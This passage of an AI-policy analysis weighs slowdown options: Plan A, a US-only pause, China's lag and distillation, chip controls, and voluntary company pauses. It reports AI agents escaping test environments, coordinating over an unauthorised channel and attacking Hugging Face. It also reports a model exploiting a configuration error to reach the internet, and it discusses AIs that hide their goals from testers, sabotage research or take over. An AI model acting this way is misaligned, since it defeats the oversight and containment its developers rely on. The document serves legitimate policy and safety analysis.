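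Any test during the slowdown might miss the most dangerous kind of failure. Kokotajlo points out that an intelligent, misaligned AI could realise what its developers want to see and hide its goals until it no longer needs to. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that people who use AIs to work on alignment would probably get wrong answers and proceed anyway. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

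Safety researchers would have expert-level AI for only about five years of the decade, from the mid-2030s to 2040, because inspectors need time to set up the system and companies then raise capability gradually. Alexander gives this stage about ten years, which would take it well past 2040. Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but any covert project would keep working during that time, so a longer pause is safe only if both sides can be sure that there isn't one. In the scenario, lie detectors and better ways of auditing AI have made them sure by 2040, though nobody knows whether engineers will build either by then.

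### Would the two countries keep to it?

The authors prefer a slowdown partly because they think even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so, but their own plan requires the same two rivals to cooperate for at least as long. Deals often broke down in the scenario's wargames, though this is weak evidence about a real deal because players lose nothing real when one fails. Arms control has a mixed record. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last of them expired in 2026, whereas the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

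One advantage of a slowdown over a halt is that it produces economic gains, which a country would put at risk by breaking the deal. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 85 percent between 2032 and 2033. Kokotajlo also imagines much closer contact between the two governments than a normal treaty involves. He compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials planned together constantly while Soviet spies infiltrated the American atomic bomb project. But that alliance had a common enemy and broke down soon after the enemy's defeat. It would be a better precedent if both governments came to see misaligned AI as a common enemy.

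Each government might still be tempted to cheat. A commenter argues that a government can always gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the agreed limit, so greater fear of AI would lower the limit without removing the temptation to exceed it. Another replies that countries sometimes keep their word even when breaking it would benefit them. Plan A relies more on inspection than on good faith. Auditors can count chips and read training code, but they can't easily tell whether a researcher has taken an idea to a covert project, or whether an official has approved a weak safety case as a favour to a company.

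### New methods keep arriving

Regulators would also have to restrict research on algorithms, and one critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion describes how this might go. An Indian company publishes a way to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the method has also made the model smarter, but the published account is too vague to show how. The American regulator has 200 employees and many other complaints to handle. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, two American companies have probably copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that it may make AIs more inclined to scheme against their developers. The president, who is also dealing with a war, would have to threaten other leaders to get the method withdrawn.

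The critic doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than half. At half speed, ten years would bring five years' worth of progress. If efficiency normally triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, developers could then reach the same capability with 243 (3⁵) times less compute. That would more than make up for a covert project's 200-fold shortage of chips if the project could use all the new methods, which Plan A requires companies to publish.

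The paper includes some algorithmic progress in its model and argues that people probably can't solve alignment without making any. It also notes that some improvements don't transfer well, such as those that only work with huge amounts of compute. This helps, but it leaves open how much progress regulators could prevent. Another drawback of publication is that algorithmic progress can't be reversed, because governments can destroy data centres when a deal collapses but can't make people forget an algorithm.

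A completely new kind of AI would be worse. One commenter under *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that software as efficient as a human brain would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second (one petaFLOP/s), roughly what a single H100 can do. A covert project with 1.5 million H100s could then run more than a million such minds. One author sees no reason why Plan A would make this breakthrough more likely than it is now. But the slowdown would last about ten years, which leaves a long time for the one breakthrough a covert project would need.

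### Who would sign, and who would gain power

Plan A argues that China would sign because it is losing the race, and a deal that keeps both countries level would suit it better than an American victory. On the podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*, Larsen and Dean discuss China's trouble with chipmaking machines and its growing shortage of compute. A commenter objects that this argument treats China as a single person, when its citizens would grow rich under Plan A but its leaders might lose much of their power over them. Another participant replies that these leaders would be in more danger if the United States won, since they might lose all their power or even their lives.

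Agreeing on what "level" means may be the harder problem. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes several critics who expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it behind and the United States to refuse any deal that gives up its lead. If they are right about both, no agreement is possible until one country becomes frightened enough to change its mind. Plan A comes close to taking China's side, because public research and a common ceiling would let Chinese companies catch up. This is intentional, since Plan A treats it as dangerous for a few companies or one government to be far ahead of everyone else.

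Naam worries instead about governments. He calls the controls on chips and research authoritarian in effect, though not in intent, and thinks they violate the spirit of the American constitution's protections for free speech and against searches. Whether the controls are justified depends on what would happen without them. If superintelligence is far off, they restrict freedom for very little benefit. If it is close, a race could leave a few companies or officials with far more power than inspectors would have. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doesn't know how close it is. He prefers Plan A to proposals in which a few "good" actors dominate AI, because under mutually assured compute destruction a government can shut down everyone's AI but not just its enemies'. He suggests that supporters and critics agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent,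 that would make both sides more open to a slowdown.

The dividend creates a different kind of dependence. Kokotajlo warns that governments in a race would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer need, and Plan A also leaves 92 percent of Americans in that position by 2036. They would have money and a vote, and the hope in Plan A is that trustworthy AI advisers would help them use that vote well, but a later government could still cut the payments.

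The slowdown cannot begin without a US president who wants it, and President Trump opposed a slowdown in September. One of the scenario's authors doubts that the US government will adopt Plan A, no matter when superintelligence arrives. This author expects political support to grow as AI changes more of people's lives, but fears it may come too late.

The plan's timing has become a serious problem since July. Under Plan A, a deal beginning in 2029 holds AI at about the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, but Lifland and colleagues now think AI may well pass that level before 2028. If it does, governments that keep to the scenario's schedule will start negotiating at least a year after companies have passed the level where the plan was meant to stop them. An earlier deal would have to rely on the stopgap for longer, because the monitoring devices still need one or two years of work.

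## A slowdown by the United States without China

The American government could slow down its own companies without waiting for China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes this as a first step towards an agreement like Plan A. It thinks the government could order a slowdown today with very little preparation.

A U.S. government order to slow down would bind all American companies at once, so their leads over one another would no longer matter. L would be the American lead over the best Chinese developer. How long the slowdown could last depends on L and on how much of China's speed comes from following American companies closely.

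### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. American models have led the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by four to fourteen months, averaging seven. More recently, Epoch put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

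Comparisons of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which most leading Chinese developers release, give a shorter lag. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and not all open models are Chinese.

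In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports these figures but doesn't mention that they cover only cyber tasks). The Chinese developer Moonshot describes its Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, but Chris McGuire said in a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that a joint American and British assessment put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

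Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. He attributes the difference to Chinese developers tuning their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. An American government study in May found a gap similar to the one Ihle found on private tests.

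Some reports give the gap as a difference in test scores, not as a length of time. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small difference in scores can take many months to make up. The size of the difference also depends on the test. By late November, the best American model scored 65 on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47.

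All the lags above are backward-looking. The length of a pause depends on what scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the forward-looking gap. This gap is a forecast and much harder to estimate. Even the backward-looking gap fluctuates, because companies release models every few weeks or months and a single release can change it considerably.

### What China gains by following

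In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, tried to estimate how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. It puts China about 6 to 7 months behind the United States at present, and about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not benefit from following American companies.

The smaller figure comes mainly from Epoch's average. For the larger one, ChinaTalk uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, even counting what those rivals rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation closes 6.5 months of that gap, which 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares to giving Chinese companies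 four times as many chips. Adding those 6.5 months to Epoch's seven gives 13.5.

The evidence for the 6.5 months is thin. IFP calibrated its estimate on a few cases, including DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger one improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This large gain doesn't show how many months a developer near the frontier would save. Saif Khan thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, which agrees with IFP, but he helped write IFP's policy proposals and may be drawing on the same evidence.

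The figures are also not quite consistent. ChinaTalk thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than Epoch's estimate, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, but its headline figures leave this out. If China is really nine months behind and compute alone would put it 13 months behind, drafting shortens the lag by only four months. If drafting shortens it by 6.5 months, China would be more than 15 months behind without it. The estimate of 13 to 14 months could therefore easily be wrong by a couple of months in either direction.

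ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months because distillation is only part of it. American companies pay high prices for new training data and for the simulated tasks AI systems practise on, and followers can often buy the same material much more cheaply a few months later. Followers also learn which ideas work. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about the system was public.

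Others think people exaggerate China's dependence on American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a useful start in learning to reason but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can help a company catch up but is unlikely to put it ahead. An American pause would slow ByteDance less than it would slow a company that depends on the outputs of American models.

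### How drafting changes the arithmetic

The earlier formula assumed that the rival keeps going at full pace. Suppose instead that its pace falls to r when the leader slows to v. After t months the rival stands at rt and the leader at L + vt, so they draw level when

rt = L + vt, which gives t = L/(r − v).

If a leader with a six-month lead (L = 6) stops (v = 0) and the rival falls to half pace (r = 0.5), the lead lasts 12 months. Without drafting, the rival would keep its full pace and the lead would last six months. If the rival's pace r is no greater than the leader's pace v, the rival never catches up.

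The rival's pace also depends on the leader's, because the rival can still copy the leader's work after the leader slows down. In the table, a drafting rival is assumed to get half its pace from its own work and half from the leader's. All the figures are illustrative.

| Rival | Leader's pace v | Rival's pace r | Months until they draw level | Delay to the frontier, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
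| Does not draft | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Does not draft | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Drafts for half its pace | 0 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Drafts for half its pace | 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 | 12 |

Drafting doubles the delay in this example, whether the leader stops or goes at half pace.

The AI Futures Project's estimates are close to this. It puts the raw American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so r would be between a third and two thirds. It gives no calculation for the catch-up time. It thinks an American slowdown without China could gain at most "a year or so".

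Even a year may be optimistic, because a Chinese company six months behind could learn from everything American companies released before they stopped. It would keep most of its pace at first and slow down only as it ran out of things to copy. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project suggests might help the Chinese company, because it would require American companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. That would stop them from training new models but leave plenty of output for others to distil.

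Companies are already trying to prevent distillation. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that even if a company hides its model's reasoning, customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. If the defences work, China should fall further behind before any pause begins. A pause would then deprive China of less, so planners can't add the full 6.5 months again to the larger gap.

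### Limits on compute or on automated research

ChinaTalk compares two policies. The first restricts the inputs companies use to make AI more capable, either compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute. Losing a large share of compute therefore shrinks the lead less than one might expect.

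In IFP's figures, 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months of lead. If every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. Cutting research compute in half would then shorten American companies' lead by roughly three months, and cutting it by three quarters would shorten it by roughly six and a half.

The AI Futures Project suggests a much deeper cut. Once AI can do all of a company's programming, the company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. The project assumes that discoveries from the safety research would help capability as much as another 5 percent of compute would. For a company that had previously spent half its compute on capability, this would amount to a fivefold cut and a delay of about seven and a half months. That is slightly longer than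 the measured gap, so on these figures America would stay ahead only if China also lost a good part of what it gains by following close behind.

Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to stop them from disguising other work as safety research. As with Plan A's transparency rule, having to share discoveries would make capability work less profitable. But companies would hesitate to use their latest secret methods in safety experiments, which would make some of the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would start the share at 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked.

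A limit on automated research would target recursive self-improvement more directly. Companies could use AI in their research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before the company could use it to develop the next one. The rule would also delay any chance for a misaligned AI to sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. It would slow companies substantially only if AI speeds up research a lot, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near might still accept it. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research.

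A fixed share of compute also provides most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when that time is worth less to safety researchers. The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer to limit risk itself, with outside experts estimating each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover. In its example, racing from automated programming to AI better than top human experts takes a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of takeover. Rules that still keep America ahead of China cut that chance to about 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent per company per month. These numbers are only illustrative, and the AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about them. They also show how little safety a year might add if alignment is hard.

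### Longer delays before release

Under ChinaTalk's second policy, companies would keep developing AI at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. Suppose drafting gains China about six months and American companies delay their releases by another six. Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries' released models might hardly change. America's lead in unreleased models would probably hold, and might even grow.

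But lead time ends when anyone has built a dangerous system, whether or not they have released it. A company twelve months from building one is still twelve months away if it adds six months of testing before release. During the testing, the system could escape or help build a more dangerous successor. ChinaTalk itself says release delays are not a form of pacing.

Release delays could still make a later pause longer. If American companies are twelve months from dangerous capability and China is six months behind them, China reaches it in eighteen months. If release delays set China back another six months, it takes twenty-four, and the United States could stop at the threshold for a year instead of six months without falling behind, provided its companies recognise the threshold in time.

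Longer delays also give companies more power. Fist and Khan of IFP worry that, if progress accelerates, a company could have much better AI than the public and a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. Governments would need access to unreleased models to notice this.

In June the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Because the government has already restricted the use of a finished model, a rule on releases would be a smaller political step than a limit on development, but it would do much less for safety research.

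### Going only as fast as China

Another option is to slow down only as much as China's progress allows. The AI Futures Project suggests something close to this, that the United States could speed up again if China were about to become dominant. This approach would also let Washington adjust how much risk it accepts, tightening the rules if China did the same and loosening them if China accelerated.

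In the formula, the United States would use up most of its lead and then set v equal to r to keep the rest of the gap constant. A follower just behind the leader has little left to copy, so its pace depends mostly on its own work. Suppose, for illustration, that China could manage half of full pace alone, and that the United States has a six-month lead and wants to keep one month as a margin. American companies could stop for ten months and then continue at half pace, which would delay the frontier by another six months every year. China's pace would rise, though, if it got more chips or if its own AI began to speed up research.

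The main weakness of using the US lead for a slowdown is the small margin it would leave over China. Washington would have to detect a one-month gap, but current estimates of the gap differ by several months and mostly miss unreleased models. American companies would also need time to restart large training runs. If China found a better method, the two countries could end up in a close race with more dangerous AI than they have now. A larger margin would be safer but would leave less of the lead for safety research.

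### Chips and theft

Chip controls could make a slowdown last longer by slowing China too. On IFP's figures, each halving of Chinese compute would eventually add a little over three months to the American lead, so a tenfold advantage in compute would be worth about eleven months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the same advantage is worth one to two years.

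The United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but Chinese companies get much of their computing power from American chips. They buy some legally, including gaming cards that fall just below the export limits, and smugglers bring in others. The largest source is rented time in foreign data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers carried suitcases full of hard drives to Malaysia because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

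A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts large-scale renting of computing power. Foreign data centres that already rent it out on that scale may need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The first effects may already be visible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu has missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because of better defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could delay it into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing. These claims come from anonymous sources, and a late release doesn't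 prove that the gap will last. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that the defences against distillation will take effect sooner, on updates to existing models, while losing rented compute would affect the large training runs behind new ones.

Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, so this is an optimistic upper range. China may also replace some of the chips it loses access to. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and one consultant told VOA that 2027 will be critical for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

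Theft could undo all of this, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined government. Distillation can copy a model's abilities without a break-in, as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out. Once one Chinese company has copied them, others can copy them from that company. Racing ahead with poor security might give China the most dangerous models soon after America builds them. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when superhuman AI arrives.

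### Preparing before deciding

IFP would not order a slowdown yet. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. IFP found some support for their claim that companies are close to automating their research, but thought it much less clear how this would affect progress and how dangerous it would be. It noted that, as of August, Epoch's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. METR's later finding at Anthropic makes acceleration more plausible, though it covers only one company.

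IFP proposes conditional pacing. The government would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If companies crossed that threshold, incentives would move their compute and staff towards safety research, protection against the effects of AI, or wider use of existing systems. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, which makes the plan easier to support but means it could provide very little extra time. IFP hasn't yet said where the thresholds should be.

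Preparation could start now. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, warn that the kind of pacing they have in mind will be impossible without it. They look for measures that would be useful even if the danger proves small, don't put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage, and are hard for a government to misuse. Among other things, they want companies to report on automated research, intelligence agencies to learn more about foreign AI, and engineers to build a data centre whose activities outsiders can verify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI, would get at least $84 million a year and advise senior officials directly.

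IFP also wants to extend the American lead through tighter chip controls, action against distillation and better protection for model weights. Under its plan, the government would use existing talks with China to prepare shared guidelines and ways to verify compliance with an agreement. IFP favours acting early partly for political reasons. If AI causes a serious accident first, frightened politicians might ban new data centres, which would block useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

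The forecasts in the first section leave perhaps a year or two for all this, so a government that prepares but waits for clear proof of danger could act too late. The AI Futures Project would start now with a small mandatory share for safety research, so that officials and companies learn how to enforce the rules before they need them.

### Washington's objection

The Trump administration has restricted China's access to chips without asking American companies to slow down. Its AI plan is titled "Winning the Race". David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, argued that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create but that America must stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican ally, said that a moratorium would cost America its advantage and that companies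 can regulate themselves. The Bessent and Johnson remarks are from Reuters, as cited in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

If China keeps its full pace, the United States would lose first place within months during a long unilateral pause. ChinaTalk argues that China probably wouldn't keep its full pace. Astral Codex Ten adds that most safety rules cause far too little delay to decide the race.

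In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the idea that China would simply race on and win. The AI Futures Project hopes that China might follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe. There is little evidence for this so far. Chinese commentators in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Sputnik, see American calls for restraint as another way to hold China back. Tighter chip controls would give the United States more time on its own, but they would probably strengthen that suspicion and could make a joint slowdown harder to agree on.

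80,000 Hours also doubts that American policy has followed the administration's own reasoning. Sacks, for example, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales while warning that every month counted. In January the government approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China, although Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it. The November rule is stricter, but it still allows exceptions.

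Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead over China would make Washington comfortable with slowing down. She asked people there how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Officials can always point to something else that might help China, such as its electricity supply or its many engineers, even though access to advanced chips is a tighter limit. Amodei also thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he wants to make that lead as large as possible first. Qian notes that one way to enlarge it is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. That would bring dangerous capability closer and use up the time that the larger lead was meant to provide.

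## Voluntary slowdowns by AI companies

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down without waiting for the US government to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for an extra year or two. The longest training-run delay either company has announced is at least six weeks.

### What people in the industry have asked for

In July, more than 1,300 employees wrote to the American government, asking only for work on ways to pace AI development. That work would make a slowdown possible without starting one.

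In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. About 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack, according to a METR investigation cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

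His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, outside experts with ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
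3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Embedded evaluators don't themselves give safety research more time, but without them outsiders would have to rely on a company's own claim that it had slowed down.

Amodei believes that if companies used even an extra year or two for alignment before models reach "critical levels of capability", they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Where he makes this claim, he gives an argument but no calculation. In 2023, he says, models were too weak for a slowdown to help, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. This argument explains why a year is worth more now than it was in 2023,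 but not why one or two years would be enough. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough. In the AI Futures Project's illustrative example, an American slowdown that gains about a year still leaves a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all supported the essay, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Musk expressed his support in three words, and neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Altman soon added that by "pacing" he did not mean stopping, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*.

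### What the second essay changes

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

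Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the proposed rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases, and companies would have to accept embedded evaluators. Companies that reached certain capability thresholds could not continue without matching improvements in safety and security. The power to block internal training matters most for lead time, because delaying a release doesn't extend it.

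The law would also impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much time this might gain. If there are six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and nothing progresses during each wait, the total is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a large overestimate.

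On the same assumptions, the proposed legal wait would gain between 360 and 540 days, which reaches the lower end of Amodei's year or two. But research would continue during the wait, because companies could still use their older models. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days delays progress by W(1 − 1/s) days. The speeds in the table are illustrative.

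| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait, six generations | 60-day wait, six generations | 90-day wait, six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Twice as fast | 42 days | 180 days | 270 days |
| No research possible without it | 84 days | 360 days | 540 days |

The rule therefore gains little time while new models are only slightly better at research than old ones, and it gains more as recursive self-improvement takes hold. To gain a full year in the middle case, regulators would have to set the wait at about four months.

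### What the companies have given up

OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

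OpenAI paused advanced AI training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after eleven days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws. Even eleven days can therefore be useful for security, but much alignment research takes longer.

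| Date (2026) | Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for deployment | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | At least ten days from the announcement |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Eleven days |
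| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its defences against misuse improve |
| From 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

Only some of these restraints stopped training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns among its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, but kept developing its successors. By 22 November the company was publishing measurements, discussed in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, for GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. Shelving Astra kept a product from customers for a while but gave safety researchers little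 or no extra time before dangerous capability. Anthropic's pause in releases also gives them little or no extra time if its internal work continues.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, comes closer to a real slowdown. Amodei says that no incident caused it and that he will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. But during such a delay, a company can keep improving its existing models and look for better methods for the next run. Anthropic's research has become 1.9 times as fast, so even if the company stopped all capability work for six weeks a year, it would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it previously made in about 87.

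Moving technical employees to safety and security could slow Anthropic's capability research more over a year than a six-week delay would. Anthropic had already transferred dozens, and Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others are now following, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, though, so Anthropic could move these employees back.

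### Why company pauses don't add up to industry time

Suppose each company would reach dangerous capability after Tᵢ weeks at full speed and stops for pᵢ weeks along the way. The first dangerous system then arrives after

min(Tᵢ + pᵢ) weeks,

the smallest of these sums across all companies. If company A is 50 weeks away and company B is 53, and A alone stops for six weeks, B gets there first and the delay is only three weeks. If B also stops for two weeks, it arrives after 55 weeks and A after 56. Between them they have given up eight weeks, but the frontier has moved by five. A third company that is 54 weeks away and never stops would reduce the delay to four.

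Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that pauses can't count on the others to pause at the same time. Anthropic kept releasing models in the autumn, including updates to its most advanced ones, according to Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. By the end of November, OpenAI was citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

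Company policies make fewer firm promises than they once did. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic also promised to define each level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without defining the fourth as fully as it had promised, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

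A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses make sense for a company that expects its rivals to continue, but if every company has one, the least careful company can loosen the rules for all of them.

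Amodei's promise to stop if AI can't be built safely has no such condition. Its weakness is that Anthropic would be judging its own work under commercial pressure. Zvi says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would notice the problem in time and then stop.

An agreement between companies would solve part of the problem, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a private pact to delay new models could count as such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wants companies to work on common standards in the meantime because legislation takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Shared tests are probably easier to defend in court than a shared limit on progress, but they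 gain less time.

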